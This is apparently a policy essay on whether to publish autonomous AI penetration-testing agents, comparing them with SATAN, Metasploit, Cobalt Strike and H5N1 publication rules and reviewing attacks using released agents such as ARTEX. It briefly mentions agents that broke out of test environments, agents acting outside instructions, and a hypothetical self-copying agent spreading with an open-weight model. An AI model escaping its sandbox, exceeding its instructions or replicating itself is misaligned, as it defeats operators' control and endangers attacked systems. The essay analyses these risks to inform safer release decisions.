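If most of an agent's later gain in capability comes from better models, however, the harness's author contributes little to it. Happe and Cito make this argument for Cochise, whose 630 lines of code contain no model. The 300-server test supports it, since changing only the model raised the success rate from roughly one server in ten to two in three.

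But that test doesn't measure what publishing a particular harness adds. An attacker with a new model could use another harness, perhaps an ordinary coding assistant, so the comparison needs at least two harnesses and two models. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a plain harness solves 10 out of 100 tasks with an old model and 60 with a new one, while the published harness solves 20 and 65. The published harness now solves 45 more tasks than before, but its advantage over the plain one has fallen from ten tasks to five. That advantage is the author's contribution, and it could instead grow if the published harness made better use of the new model than the plain one did.

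Testing one harness with two models, as Happe and colleagues recommend, shows how much the model affects the results. Measuring the harness's effect also requires a plain harness for comparison. Each combination of model and harness needs the same tasks, budget and number of attempts, and the targets should preferably have no published solutions.

Many existing comparisons don't meet these conditions. Lovelace and colleagues found that the older version of PentestGPT, running the open-weight model Kimi K2.5, solved one of three test machines and completed about half the steps on the other two. The newer version, running Claude Opus 4.8, solved all three every time. The model, the harness and the human's role had all changed, so the researchers don't attribute the gap to any one of them.

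Other evidence suggests that harnesses still matter. Happe and Cito tried a minimal harness designed for software engineering on their test network. It managed the first stage of an attack but did not get much further, although they tried it with only one model. Tech Times reports that results on CAIBench, a set of cybersecurity tests, differed by a factor of up to 2.6 depending on how researchers paired models with harnesses.

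Happe and Cito expect the best models to need less and less help from a harness. They also cite research in which more structured harnesses improved smaller models. That finding weakens their reply, because smaller open-weight models are the easiest to run privately, where no provider can refuse a request. Even so, open-weight models may not need a specialised harness either. Kimi K2 Thinking, the best open-weight model in the 300-server test, reached 53% with a simple one.

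The reply is fairly convincing for a minimal research harness used with a leading model, but weaker for a polished product such as ARTEX. Researchers ran all of these tests, so the scores don't measure how much a convenient harness helps someone who could not have set up the attack alone.

### Responsibility for later gains

If a better model makes an old harness more harmful, the user who attacks someone with it is still primarily responsible. Happe and colleagues also consider the philosopher Floridi's broader view that several people's individually harmless actions can together cause a serious wrong. By default, he holds everyone who contributed fully responsible, whatever they intended. A harness's author could then share responsibility for an attack that became possible only years later.

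Happe and colleagues use a thought experiment to argue against blaming a tool-maker whose safeguards fail against a newer model. People are normally blamed only for harm they could have foreseen and prevented, so blaming the tool-maker later would mean judging the release by knowledge nobody had at the time. The same holds if the provider, not the user, upgrades the model. The tool-maker may still have other duties because of their role.

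The argument is sound, but it protects fewer authors than it may seem to. It may be impossible to predict exactly how a future model will get around a safeguard, but it is much easier to predict that future models will be better at hacking, as Happe and Cito do in their audit. Wei and colleagues note that US liability law may require developers to consider foreseeable modifications, and swapping the model is very foreseeable when a harness lets users choose it.

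Authors can also prevent some of the harm by not publishing the code. Once it is out, they can do little about new models, so it is fair to judge them on whether the release was reasonable given the improvement they should have expected. The thought experiment does little to excuse an author who added no safeguards, because it assumes that the tool-maker used the best ones available.

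## Norms and law for exploit frameworks

Security researchers were publishing general-purpose attack tools decades before language models could run them. Like autonomous agents, these tools had no single vendor to warn, so their makers took other precautions, such as warning defenders in advance, holding back the most intrusive parts or checking who was buying. The precautions differed between SATAN (a free network scanner from 1995), the Metasploit framework and Cobalt Strike (a commercial product from 2012).

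### SATAN

Dan Farmer and Wietse Venema wrote SATAN so that administrators could check their own networks. In *What SATAN Is* (1995), a message they posted a month before the release, they explained that the program reported well-known problems without exploiting them and told the user how to fix each one. Intruders had long known about these problems. Farmer and Venema added that they had more intrusive tools, which they did not plan to release publicly.

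Many people were alarmed anyway. *California biker lets Satan ride out on the Internet* (Brown, 1995) quoted an industry newspaper that compared the release to mailing assault rifles to random homes. Farmer, who had recently become head of security at the computer maker Silicon Graphics, left the company over the release. He said in *Interview with Dan Farmer* (Farrow, 2014) that the company had given him the choice of limiting the release to its customers, making SATAN a company product, dropping the release or leaving.

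SATAN's critics had a valid concern. Brown explained that the flaws were already public, but few people besides dedicated administrators knew where to find the information. SATAN put it all in one place and made it easy to use.

Farmer and Venema gave the coordination centre now known as CERT/CC an early copy of SATAN. CERT Coordination Center's *Security Administrator Tool for Analyzing Networks (SATAN)* (1995), an advisory published two days before the tool's release, listed the ten or so problems SATAN looked for, pointed to the fixes and explained how to notice a scan. The centre warned that other people could extend SATAN with code that broke into systems. It also warned that honest users might scan other people's networks by accident, because SATAN could go on to scan machines that nobody had specified, and urged them to set explicit limits first.

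The advisory issued before SATAN's release is the nearest precedent for giving advance notice of an attack agent. It reached everyone who might be a target, and it could list exactly what to repair because SATAN ran a fixed set of checks.

The disaster predicted for SATAN's release did not happen. Pessimists Archive's *Before MYTHOS, SATAN* (2026) reports that the program was downloaded more than 10,000 times within a few weeks. Donn Parker, a security expert who had predicted that it would wreck the internet, conceded a month later that this had not happened yet. A contributor to Bugtraq, a security mailing list, could not understand the panic, since similar programs had long been available and intruders had their own.

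But the release did not make the internet secure either. In 1996 Farmer used SATAN to audit thousands of websites and found many unpatched flaws.

Pessimists Archive, in a post sponsored by a free-speech group, compares the alarm over Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that can find unknown flaws, to the case of SATAN. But SATAN only reported known problems, so its harmless release is little evidence that releasing a tool that also exploits what it finds would be harmless.

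### Metasploit

*Metasploit and Money* (Moore, 2010) says that the first version of Metasploit had 11 working exploits in October 2003, and that most people who noticed it thought it was a terrible idea or badly made. In Rapid7's *Discovering a New Path in Asset Discovery* (2019), Moore recalled that many people at the time did not think such a tool was safe or should even be legal to use.

Moore wanted exploits that professionals could rely on, but the public ones often lacked the information a tester needed to adapt them. Metasploit's core developers therefore rewrote most of what newcomers sent in, often replacing a contributor's first two or three modules completely. Moore describes this as a way of maintaining quality, and he doesn't mention anyone rejecting a module because it was too dangerous.

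Moore told Greenemeier (2006), in *Q&A*, that each Metasploit module's author decided when to release it and that the project did not enforce anyone's idea of responsible disclosure. He usually waited for a patch himself but made exceptions for slow vendors. By 2013 he had a more regular practice, which he described to Koziol (2013) in *HD Moore on Security*. Rapid7 told the vendor first and CERT/CC 15 days later, and the advisory came out at about day 60, when CERT/CC's 45-day deadline expired. Moore usually waited another 30 days before adding the exploit to Metasploit, a delay he called a courtesy.

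On The Decibel Podcast, he defended publishing exploits. He said others had wanted disclosure rules that ruled out sharing them, which would have left all the power with software vendors and none with their customers. His experience with Microsoft gave this some support. During his July 2006 campaign to publish browser flaws, the company stopped sending him progress updates. He told Greenemeier that it replied about more than 90 outstanding issues only after somebody posted a working exploit for one flaw.

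Metasploit's difficulty also limited misuse early on, but its developers set out to make it easier to use. Moore told Greenemeier that they had first meant it for people who knew what they were doing. But by 2006, 90% of users ran it on Windows, where it worked less well, and the team was adding a graphical interface. In Dark Reading's *HD Moore Unplugged*, he said he wanted administrators who weren't exploit experts to be able to judge whether they needed a patch. That is a good defensive reason, but the changes also helped unskilled attackers.

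The project also gave up most legal control over copies. A security company had used an early version's code in a commercial product and contributed nothing back, which the original licence allowed. The developers switched to a stricter licence, but in 2008 Moore adopted the BSD licence, which lets anyone copy, change and sell the code. In his account of the licensing arguments, Moore discusses credit and competition but not criminal use.

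### Cobalt Strike

Cobalt Strike lets penetration testers remotely control machines they have broken into by sending instructions from command-and-control servers. Happe notes that companies selling such tools often check buyers' backgrounds, while anyone can download open-source equivalents such as Sliver and Mythic.

Vetting could not keep Cobalt Strike away from criminals, who used cracked copies that work without a valid licence. According to TechTarget, this abuse began when the product debuted in 2012. Ransomware groups were among the users, and their victims included hospitals and other healthcare organisations.

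In April 2023 Fortra, the owner of Cobalt Strike, acted with Microsoft and Health-ISAC, a group through which healthcare organisations share security information, to remove illegal copies of the software. Microsoft's *Stopping cybercriminals from abusing security tools* (2023) describes this as a change of method for Microsoft, which had previously gone after the servers behind a particular malware family rather than illegal copies of a legitimate product. WinBuzzer's *Microsoft and Fortra Partner to Thwart Cobalt Strike Ransomware Attacks* (2023) reports that a federal court in New York issued an order on 31 March allowing the partners to notify internet providers and national response teams about the criminals' servers.

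They could also take over the addresses and domains those servers used, Errol Weiss of Health-ISAC told Pallardy in *Microsoft Teams Up to Take Legal Action Against Cybercriminals*. Weiss expected this to slow the criminals down and raise their costs, but not to stop them.

Britain's National Crime Agency led a parallel police operation. The Record's *Malicious use of Cobalt Strike down 80% after crackdown, Fortra says* reports that police flagged 690 internet addresses to providers in 27 countries, and the providers took down 593 of them. Fortra and its partners also seized more than 200 domains. Fortra's *Cobalt Strike Takedown Effort Cuts Cracked Versions by 80%* (2025) credits the partnership with the 80% drop and says that attackers' copies in the United States now last less than a week.

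Fortra is reporting on its own success, and a count of cracked copies doesn't show whether their users gave up or switched tools. Recorded Future's *2025 Year in Review* suggests that at least some switched. Cobalt Strike still made up about half of Recorded Future's detections of offensive security tools in 2025, but its share was falling while RedGuard, Ligolo and Supershell grew. Recorded Future cautions that comparisons between years are unreliable because it keeps adding new detections. The drop could therefore partly reflect better detection of the other tools.

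### How far attackers adopt published tools

People argued about open release for years without much data. In 2020, Paul Litvak, a researcher at the security company Intezer, tried to provide some. *The OST map* describes how he compiled open-source offensive tools with many different settings to generate the code patterns they could produce, then searched for those patterns in a database of millions of malware samples. *Malware cartographers offer their insights* (The Daily Swig, 2020) reports that he checked 80 projects this way and added 29 script-based tools from security companies' reports. *malware gangs love open source* (2020) gives a total of 129 tools.

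Litvak found published code in the malware of attackers at every level, from ransomware gangs to government agencies. The attackers most often took libraries for hiding code in a computer's memory and tools for controlling a machine remotely. He divided them into three groups. The least skilled copied code they barely understood. A middle group, mostly cybercriminals, adapted public tools, and the most capable built public code into their own toolsets.

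Some capable attackers used public tools even when they had alternatives. Turla, which Litvak mentions in connection with state-sponsored attackers, had used Metasploit for two years to gain its first foothold. If the victim noticed, investigators found only traces of a tool that anyone could have used. Criminal groups used public tools to save development work.

The study is good evidence that attackers reuse published code. It can't show how many attacks would have failed without that code, and Litvak didn't measure the benefit to defenders.

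*From IOCs to Group Profiles* (Saha, Lindorfer and Caballero, 2025) gives newer figures by combining two public databases, MITRE ATT&CK and Malpedia, that summarise reports on known attackers. The databases covered 807 groups, but only 264 had any software recorded. Of those 264, 46 (about 17%) had used Mimikatz, a free tool for extracting passwords, 26 (about 10%) had used Cobalt Strike, and 15 (about 6%) had used Empire, an open-source framework for controlling compromised machines.

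The true shares could be higher, because most published reports cover only part of what a group does. The databases also contain more about well-known groups, especially those working for governments, than about the unskilled attackers whom published tools probably help most.

The same data show that many groups don't depend on shared tools. Saha and colleagues found that 213 of the groups, about four in five of those with recorded software, had used at least one piece of software that nobody else was known to use, not counting ordinary tools. Withholding a public tool would presumably delay such groups more than stop them.

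The researchers also listed the ten vulnerabilities exploited by the most groups, and found public exploit code for nine. Publication didn't necessarily cause the attacks. Four of the ten vulnerabilities were in Microsoft Office, and a flaw in such popular software attracts both attackers and people who publish exploits.

### The dispute over open release

Open release is normal among researchers as well as companies. *Bridging the Gap* (2024) examined 100 hacking tools from research, nearly all of it peer-reviewed, and found the source code for 59 on GitHub.

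Litvak (2020), in *VB2020*, sets out both sides of the debate over open release. Opponents, who tend to work in defence, say it gives attackers capabilities they would otherwise have to pay to develop. Supporters say it educates defenders, keeps penetration testers' tools up to date and brings new people into an understaffed profession.

Supporters of open release often point to Mimikatz. *Misconceptions Regarding "Offensive Security Tools"* (2019), a practitioner's defence of the practice, recounts that its developer published the tool after intelligence agents stole a copy at a conference in Russia. Many security products can now counter Mimikatz. The post also argues that the Shadow Brokers' leak of hacking tools from the US National Security Agency led to fixes and better detection.

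Mimikatz is the better example in favor of publication, because at least one hostile party already had the tool and publishing it let everyone else catch up. Even so, it was the most widely shared tool in Saha and colleagues' data, years after defenders had learned to detect it. The Shadow Brokers leak is arguably evidence against publication. Microsoft had patched the main flaw a month before the leak, yet in May 2017 the WannaCry ransomware used a leaked exploit to spread through unpatched machines.

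Another argument for release is that restrictions mainly affect people who obey them. Happe cites the researcher Rad, who argued that criminals can buy equivalent tools on black markets while honest testers can't. Cobalt Strike partly supports this argument, since criminals obtained it despite the vetting. But the crackdown seems to have made illegal copies scarcer and shorter-lived, so restrictions can hinder attackers even if they don't keep the tool out of reach.

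How much harm publishing a tool does depends on the attacker and the kind of tool. Litvak called the ethics a hard question and said there was still no hard data on the benefits. He was most doubtful about remote-control tools and command-and-control frameworks, because they give an intruder everything needed for the next attack in one package. An attack agent fits that description better than most of the tools he studied. Publication can also help defenders, because attackers who reuse public code can be easier to detect. Litvak turned patterns in that code into detection rules and found malware that other products had missed.

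### Export controls

Governments have tried to control the export of these tools. The Wassenaar Arrangement is an agreement among about 40 countries on which weapons and dual-use goods need an export licence. In 2013 its members added controls on systems that generate, operate or deliver intrusion software, and on the technology for developing it, but not on the intrusion software itself. The term roughly means software that evades or defeats a computer's protections to take data or run outside instructions.

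The second part, on technology, caused most of the trouble because technology can include technical information, so a researcher might have needed a licence to send a foreign vendor the details of a flaw. Happe and colleagues describe a backlash between 2015 and 2017 from researchers, large vendors and companies that run bug bounties, which are rewards for reporting flaws. The United States declined to adopt the controls as written, and the members then narrowed them.

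The 2017 text exempts the exchange of technology for vulnerability disclosure and for responding to attacks. It also refers to the "command and control" of intrusion software, which is narrower than the earlier wording about operating and communicating with it. The United States issued its own version in 2021, with a licence exception that covers many ordinary security uses. The European Union's controls are in its Dual-Use Regulation of the same year.

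The Wassenaar lists don't control software in the public domain, which here means software available without restrictions on passing it on. Copyrighted code can qualify. A company may therefore need a licence to sell a command-and-control product to one foreign customer, while someone who publishes a similar program for anyone to download and share generally does not.

For attack agents, the rule could discourage caution, because an author who publishes a harness openly would probably be outside the controls, while one who shares it privately with a few approved testers abroad might need a licence. It is also unclear whether a harness that contains no exploits is "specially designed" for intrusion software, as the controls require, particularly if it works equally well for ordinary programming.

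Happe and colleagues conclude from the Wassenaar episode that any new export rules should define the controlled items narrowly, exempt research explicitly and be drafted with security researchers. They also doubt how much regulation can achieve, because criminals will ignore it and developers can move to countries with looser rules.

### Criminal law and China's publication rules

In criminal law, liability for supplying an exploit framework depends on the supplier's purpose. Article 6 of the Budapest Convention, a 2001 cybercrime treaty, requires member countries to outlaw making or distributing programs designed mainly for computer crime when the supplier intends them to be used for such a crime. It explicitly exempts tools meant for authorised testing, and countries may opt out of parts of the article.

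Under the convention's test of intent, someone who writes a penetration testing tool is fairly safe even if criminals later adopt it. Some national laws are stricter. The United Kingdom's Computer Misuse Act also makes it an offence to supply a tool while believing that someone is likely to use it for hacking. A developer who keeps distributing an agent after credible reports of criminal use might find it harder to mount a defence under that law than under the convention.

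China regulates publication more directly. Rules that took effect in September 2021 require vendors to report flaws in their products to the industry ministry within two days of learning about them. Researchers generally may not publish a flaw before the vendor has a fix, and they may not give unpublished details to foreign organisations other than the vendor. The rules also forbid publishing or supplying tools made specifically to exploit flaws in ways that endanger network security. China has thus made part of coordinated disclosure law, whereas Metasploit's developers left the timing to each author. But the ban on tools again depends on a tool's specific purpose, which may be unclear for a general-purpose agent.

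Happe and colleagues point out that the European Union's AI Act exempts AI systems developed solely for scientific research. But if the researchers release an agent under an open-source licence, the agent might count as in service, and stricter duties would apply if it also counted as high-risk.

Whether the export and criminal rules apply depends mainly on a tool's design and its supplier's purpose, and neither changes when a user connects a better model. An author could therefore stay within the law while the published harness becomes far more dangerous.

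### What carries over to attack agents

Advance notice carries over to agents in a weaker form. An agent's author could give a national response team an early copy, as Farmer and Venema did with SATAN. The team could then warn the public and explain how to recognise the agent's activity, but it couldn't list everything the agent might try. The advice to limit each scan is also harder to apply, because an agent may act outside its instructions, while SATAN could only follow its settings.

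Authors can easily release any tool under terms that permit only authorised use. Such terms can help show an author's purpose to a prosecutor, but they don't stop anyone from running the code. Open-source licences like Metasploit's don't contain them, so an author who wants them has to give up some of the openness that researchers value.

Customer vetting also works for agents that the author sells or hosts, but it makes little sense for agents in a public repository. A hosted agent may be easier to protect than Cobalt Strike was, because customers never receive a copy that somebody could crack.

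Fortra could take legal action against cracked copies of Cobalt Strike because it had not licensed them. The author of an agent released under a permissive licence cannot do the same, because the licence lets anyone copy it, including people who will misuse it. Courts and police can still pursue the servers that criminals use, but this targets particular intruders and does not stop the tool from spreading.

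Metasploit's developers could hold back each module until a patch was available. This delay also limits an agent that relies on Metasploit, since it can't use a module that nobody has published yet. That protection disappears when the model can write the exploit itself. An agent's author can also leave out certain tools, much as Farmer and Venema held back their intrusive ones, but users can add them back.

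Exploit frameworks required skilled operators because the tools were hard to use, not because anyone enforced a norm. Metasploit's developers were already reducing the skill required in 2006 so that more defenders could benefit. Agents reduce it much further, so their developers can rely far less on difficulty to keep careless or malicious users away.

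## Publication rules from gain-of-function research

Gain-of-function research alters an organism to give it a new ability or improve one it already has. Most of it is harmless, but a small part makes viruses or other germs deadlier or more contagious, usually to find out what might evolve in nature.

Like researchers who publish attack agents, biologists who publish dangerous gain-of-function research have no vendor to warn, and a vaccine can take months. The US government had to face this problem in 2011 because of two papers on bird flu. Its rules have since moved most of the decision about such work from the publication stage to the funding stage.

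### The H5N1 dispute

H5N1 is a strain of bird flu that rarely infects people and does not spread easily among them. About 60% of human cases are fatal, according to a World Health Organization statement reprinted in the National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013).

In 2011 Ron Fouchier's team at Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin submitted papers to *Science* and *Nature*. Both teams had made modified flu viruses that spread through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for humans in flu research. Until then, scientists had not known whether H5N1 bird flu could evolve to spread between mammals, according to *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) by the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts that advises the US government.

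The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had funded both studies, and the government asked the board to review the papers before publication. In December the board recommended publishing the general conclusions without the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The government sent this recommendation to the authors and journals as a non-binding request, according to NIH's *Press Statement on the NSABB Review of H5N1 Research* (2011). The government also said it was working on a secure way to give the details to people with a legitimate need.

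Board members called their recommendation unprecedented in the life sciences. In an article that the National Academies reprinted, they explained that the possible harm was unusually large, but governments could use the warning to prepare. They hoped to keep most of the benefit by publishing the result without the details needed to reproduce it. A security researcher who announces a flaw but keeps the exploit private makes a similar choice, although usually after a patch exists.

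The board reversed itself on 30 March 2012. By then the authors had revised their papers, and the members had seen unpublished data on the virus and received a classified security briefing. They voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's after some scientific clarifications.

The majority thought that the viruses in Fouchier's paper did not appear to be both highly lethal and able to spread through the air between ferrets, so the data would not help anyone do harm in the near term. The minority thought the viruses did appear to be both, and called the data "immediately and directly enabling". All 18 had read the same paper and questioned its author, yet they could not agree on how dangerous it was. A journal editor with two referees is unlikely to judge such a danger more reliably.

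Collins (2012) accepted the new advice on the government's behalf in *Statement by NIH Director Francis Collins, M.D., Ph.D. on the NSABB Review*. Michael Osterholm, one of the six dissenters, said the board had "kicked the can down the road", according to CIDRAP News' *NIH endorses recommendation to publish H5N1 studies*. The Dutch government separately insisted that Fouchier needed an export licence to send his paper to *Science*. He first planned to publish without one, but then applied and received it. Both papers were published by the end of June.

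On 20 January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and other flu scientists announced a voluntary 60-day pause in some of their research, according to University of Wisconsin-Madison's *Flu researchers pause for thought* (2012). The pause covered experiments that could make H5N1 more transmissible in mammals and experiments with the viruses that already spread between ferrets. US agencies joined it, according to NIH (2012). The board's chair had promoted the idea, which CIDRAP News' *Researchers announce pause in controversial H5N1 studies* traces partly to a moratorium that genetic engineers adopted in the 1970s.

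The voluntary 60-day pause on H5N1 transmission research lasted a year. In *The pause on avian H5N1 influenza virus transmission research should be ended*, Fouchier, García-Sastre and Kawaoka (2012) argued that researchers with their governments' approval should resume because pandemic preparedness depended on such studies. Work restarted in some countries in January 2013. According to *Statement of Drs. Collins and Fauci concerning intention to lift moratorium* (Collins and Fauci, 2013), US-funded scientists agreed to wait for a new system of reviewing funding decisions. The pause could hold because few laboratories could do the experiments and most of them depended on public money.

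### Openness and redaction

The board's majority expected the details to help surveillance teams look for the relevant mutations in birds and other animals, and to help officials choose vaccine strains and decide what to stockpile.

The majority also worried about international cooperation. Countries where H5N1 circulates supply the virus samples that everyone's preparations depend on, and after years of difficult negotiations, WHO's members had agreed in 2011 that these countries should share in the benefits. If the United States withheld results that might protect them, they could become less willing to send samples.

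The minority doubted that the benefits would come soon. The virus might evolve differently in nature than in a laboratory, so watching for the laboratory mutations could distract from more important ones. Existing surveillance was also too slow to catch a highly transmissible strain before it spread. The minority still agreed that cooperation mattered.

Another argument for caution is that publication cannot be undone. The board could recommend redaction in December and then full publication in March, but redacting the details after they had been published would not have made them secret again. It is therefore safer to err by waiting if the details are dangerous, as long as the delay does not leave people unprotected.

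Redaction came too late. Fouchier had already described his main result at a conference in Malta in September 2011, and editors and referees had read the full manuscripts. Removing the methods could still have hindered people outside that circle, but each further copy would have made redaction less useful. The promised system for secure access also did not exist. In March the board still described a "pressing need" for one and noted that many of the obstacles were legal.

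The Independent reported that some scientists feared sharing the virus itself with approved laboratories could lead to an accidental release. CIDRAP News' *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies* (2012) reports that the December advice had also rested partly on the danger of accidents. Redacting a paper does not prevent accidents with virus samples that already exist.

There is no public record of anyone misusing either paper. This is some evidence that the majority was right, but the experiments were hard to repeat, so that record is a poor guide to publishing something that anyone can run.

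### How oversight moved to the funding stage

The board concluded that reviewers should deal with such risks early in a project rather than when a manuscript is ready for publication. The government had just adopted that principle in its policy of 29 March 2012, which required federal agencies to assess research proposals involving certain dangerous pathogens. According to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*, agencies could respond to a risky proposal by changing the experiments, tightening safety measures or deciding how and to whom the researchers would communicate the results. If that was not enough, they could ask for voluntary redaction, classify the work or withdraw funding. A companion policy in 2014 gave universities their own review duties.

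Later rules changed which work counted and who looked at it.

| Rule | Work covered | Who reviews, and when | What they can require |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 policy | Certain experiments with listed pathogens | Funding agencies, for proposals and current projects | Changes, safety measures, limits on communication, loss of funds |
| 2014 pause | Experiments expected to make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or contagious in mammals | The government stopped new funding while advisers studied the risks | A halt to new funding; a voluntary halt to work already funded |
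| 2017 framework | Work expected to create, transfer or use enhanced pandemic pathogens | A health department panel, before funding | Changes, safeguards or refusal |
| 2024 policy | A wider range of pathogens, plus enhanced pandemic pathogens | The researcher and institution, then the funding agency; a department-level panel for the riskiest work | A plan to reduce the risks; refusal |
| 2026 policy | Work with any biological agent that could have one of seven dangerous outcomes and cause serious harm to society | The researcher and institution before applying; one independent body before funding | No funding for prohibited work; changes and safeguards for the rest |

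The 2014 pause followed several accidents at federal laboratories and lasted until December 2017, when the health department adopted its new framework. Surveillance and vaccine development were largely exempt, and the department's panel reviewed only a few projects in its first years. The broader 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025.

The day before that date, President Trump signed an executive order that suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and told the White House science office to replace the policy within 120 days. The order also called for a strategy on research done without federal money, which earlier policies had not covered, as the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* notes.

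The replacement policy came out on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bars federal agencies from funding research that seeks any of seven outcomes, or has a substantial risk of producing one, if serious harm to society could follow. The outcomes include making a biological agent more harmful or more transmissible, helping it resist treatment, and recreating an extinct one. This is the first explicit ban on such research, according to NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026).

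Research that only might have a prohibited outcome needs approval. The lead scientist must assess the project before applying for funding and confirm the assessment in writing. A committee of at least five experts at the institution helps the scientist weigh risks against benefits. If the agency is considering the proposal, the scientist and committee also write a plan to change the experiments to avoid the prohibited outcomes. A single independent, government-wide body then reviews everything, ideally within 90 days. It may also audit up to a quarter of the projects that scientists declared free of such risks.

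Review continues after the work begins. The scientist must stop if the risk grows, and must report within 24 hours any research that may now fall into the prohibited category. An institution that violates the rules can lose its current funding and become ineligible for new funding for up to five years.

The provisions on publication are milder. Journals "could consider" stricter review, and authors should describe their precautions if a journal asks for them. ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, the health department's summary, adds that the policy is not meant to impede the publication of basic or applied research.

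Even people who want tighter rules have complained about the wording. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long argued for such rules, thinks the policy could turn out too loose or too strict, according to the Chinese news site 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert, sees it as an attempt to discourage all research on infectious disease. According to the same report, 40 projects have been on hold since 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Other specialists said in Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) that the restrictions could weaken preparation for outbreaks.

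Those projects remain on hold until the review body exists and agencies have issued detailed guidance, according to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). The body was due by 18 October and the guidance by 17 November, though the policy also mentions 180 days for the guidance, which would run into January 2027. By early December there was no public sign of either. The ban still doesn't cover privately funded research, because that would take further legislation.

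### Comparing viruses with attack agents

Happe and colleagues apply the life-science approach to hacking research and find that the costs differ. Setting up a biological laboratory is expensive, which limits abuse, whereas using an existing language model costs little and spreading it further costs almost nothing. They conclude that the two fields have fundamentally different incentives.

The difference is larger when an agent's author publishes the code. Someone who reads a virology paper still has to repeat the experiment, but someone who downloads an agent has a working harness and only needs to connect a model. Publishing the code is therefore more like sending out samples of the virus than publishing a paper about it. Redaction is also simpler for agents, because authors can describe what an agent did and withhold the code. However, a research harness like Cochise is short enough that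 a skilled reader could probably build something similar from a good description, so withholding the code would mainly hinder less skilled people.

Training the model is the costly step in building an attack agent, and only a few organisations can afford to train a leading one. These organisations are perhaps the nearest equivalent to the flu laboratories, but the harness's author does not control them, and nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release.

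A government can also find and inspect a laboratory. Both H5N1 teams worked under a US programme that regulates dangerous pathogens and inspects the places that hold them. An agent's author needs only a computer and access to a model. Funding rules would not have applied to ARTEX's developer unless the project depended on a grant, but they could apply to university researchers, who have published many of the prototypes.

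Biologists' rules depend heavily on this physical step. Under the 2026 policy, scientists may generally use software to design new biological agents, and the ban applies only when they propose to make one. That distinction is sensible in biology, but an attack agent has no equivalent step, because it is complete once its author has written the program.

Countermeasures usually arrive faster in software than in biology. A vaccine against a new flu strain takes about six months to reach the public, while a vendor can sometimes write a patch in a day and distribute it to everyone at once. Fast patching favours openness about a single vulnerability, but it is a weaker reason to publish an agent. A vaccine at least protects against the virus that escaped, while an agent can move on to other flaws after one is patched.

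Agents seem less likely than contagious viruses to spread by accident. A virus that escapes from a laboratory can spread from person to person on its own, while a harness in a code repository does nothing until someone runs it. Even the agents that broke out of their test environments needed computing power and a model to continue, and an operator or model provider could cut these off. Software that copies itself can spread without such help. In 1988 the Morris worm disrupted a large part of the early internet after its author misjudged how fast it would spread. An agent that could install copies of itself and of an open-weight model on new machines would pose the same danger and could also adapt, so it deserves much stricter treatment than an ordinary penetration testing agent.

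Whether anyone can review the work before it starts depends on who is doing it. A university or company can ask its researchers for a plan before they build an agent, much as it does for experiments on people. An independent developer has no employer to ask for one, and a hobby project may become a capable agent before anyone thinks of it as research. Happe and colleagues suggest special ethics boards to judge how a tool might spread before it is published. Their example is a model that can sabotage critical infrastructure on its own, which they would test only in isolation and never release openly. But a board that first sees a finished agent would repeat the mistake of 2011, and so would conference ethics rules that apply only at submission.

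### What to take from the biologists' experience

Agent researchers should adopt review before creation. At the planning stage, nobody else has a copy of the agent, and the authors have not yet worked for a year on a paper that depends on releasing the code. They can still choose a less dangerous design, test it on an isolated network, or decide to publish only the results. These choices don't require knowing exactly how capable the agent will be, which reviewers probably couldn't predict.

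The review should also continue after the work begins, as it does under the 2026 policy. An approval based on last year's models may no longer be valid, and the authors can still stop and reconsider until they publish.

Deciding which projects need review is harder. A list of dangerous tools would soon be out of date, but the tuberculosis projects show the problem with using a broad description of risk instead. Novelty is also a poor test. Happe and colleagues point out that even a minor, scientifically uninteresting improvement can be alarming if it makes attacks much cheaper. It would make more sense to review agents that can carry out most of an intrusion without help, or that target systems where a failure could kill people, and to exempt small teaching examples.

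The majority accepted publication of Fouchier's paper because the data did not seem to enable harm in the near term, and anyone who wanted to misuse them would still have needed a laboratory and considerable skill. This reasoning does not apply to attack agents, which are built to do the skilled work for their users. Happe and colleagues report that someone used an open-source harness to hack Thailand's Ministry of Finance autonomously.

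## What released agents have given attackers

Published attack agents could make intrusions faster or cheaper, let one person attack more targets, or let people attack without the skill to do so themselves. Incident reports from 2026 give good evidence of greater scale and low cost. The evidence on speed is patchier, and hardly anyone has measured how much the agents help unskilled attackers.

### HexStrike and Villager

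In 2025, attackers discussed using released agents, but there was little evidence that they had succeeded. In September, the security company Check Point reported that people on criminal forums were discussing how to use HexStrike AI against newly disclosed flaws in Citrix network equipment. Some claimed to have succeeded, but people who sell access to hacked systems have reason to exaggerate.

The same month, another company, Straiker, warned about Villager, a Chinese developer's agent that had been downloaded more than 10,000 times in about two months. Download counts include downloads by researchers and automated copying, and Straiker did not link the tool to a particular attack.

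The evidence on HexStrike was firmer by late 2026 because CISA had observed intruders using it, but the agency does not give separate figures for each tool.

### ARTEX

The FBI says intruders have used ARTEX since at least August 2026, the month after its release. Their targets include banks, governments, defence companies, hospitals, energy suppliers and law firms. The ARTEX repository gained an estimated 1,500 to 2,000 stars (users' bookmarks) within ten weeks.

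The FBI singles out two campaigns. In South Korea, intruders took the personal information of about 67,000 people from financial institutions. CrowdStrike's *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026) describes this campaign without identifying the attacker. In the other campaign, intruders compromised a cloud backup service run by ConnectWise, which sells software for managing other companies' computers. They could then access more than 2,250 customer accounts, though the FBI doesn't say how many they entered. Greig's *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at 'machine speed'* (2026) reports that Microsoft blamed Chinese state-backed hackers for the ConnectWise attack.

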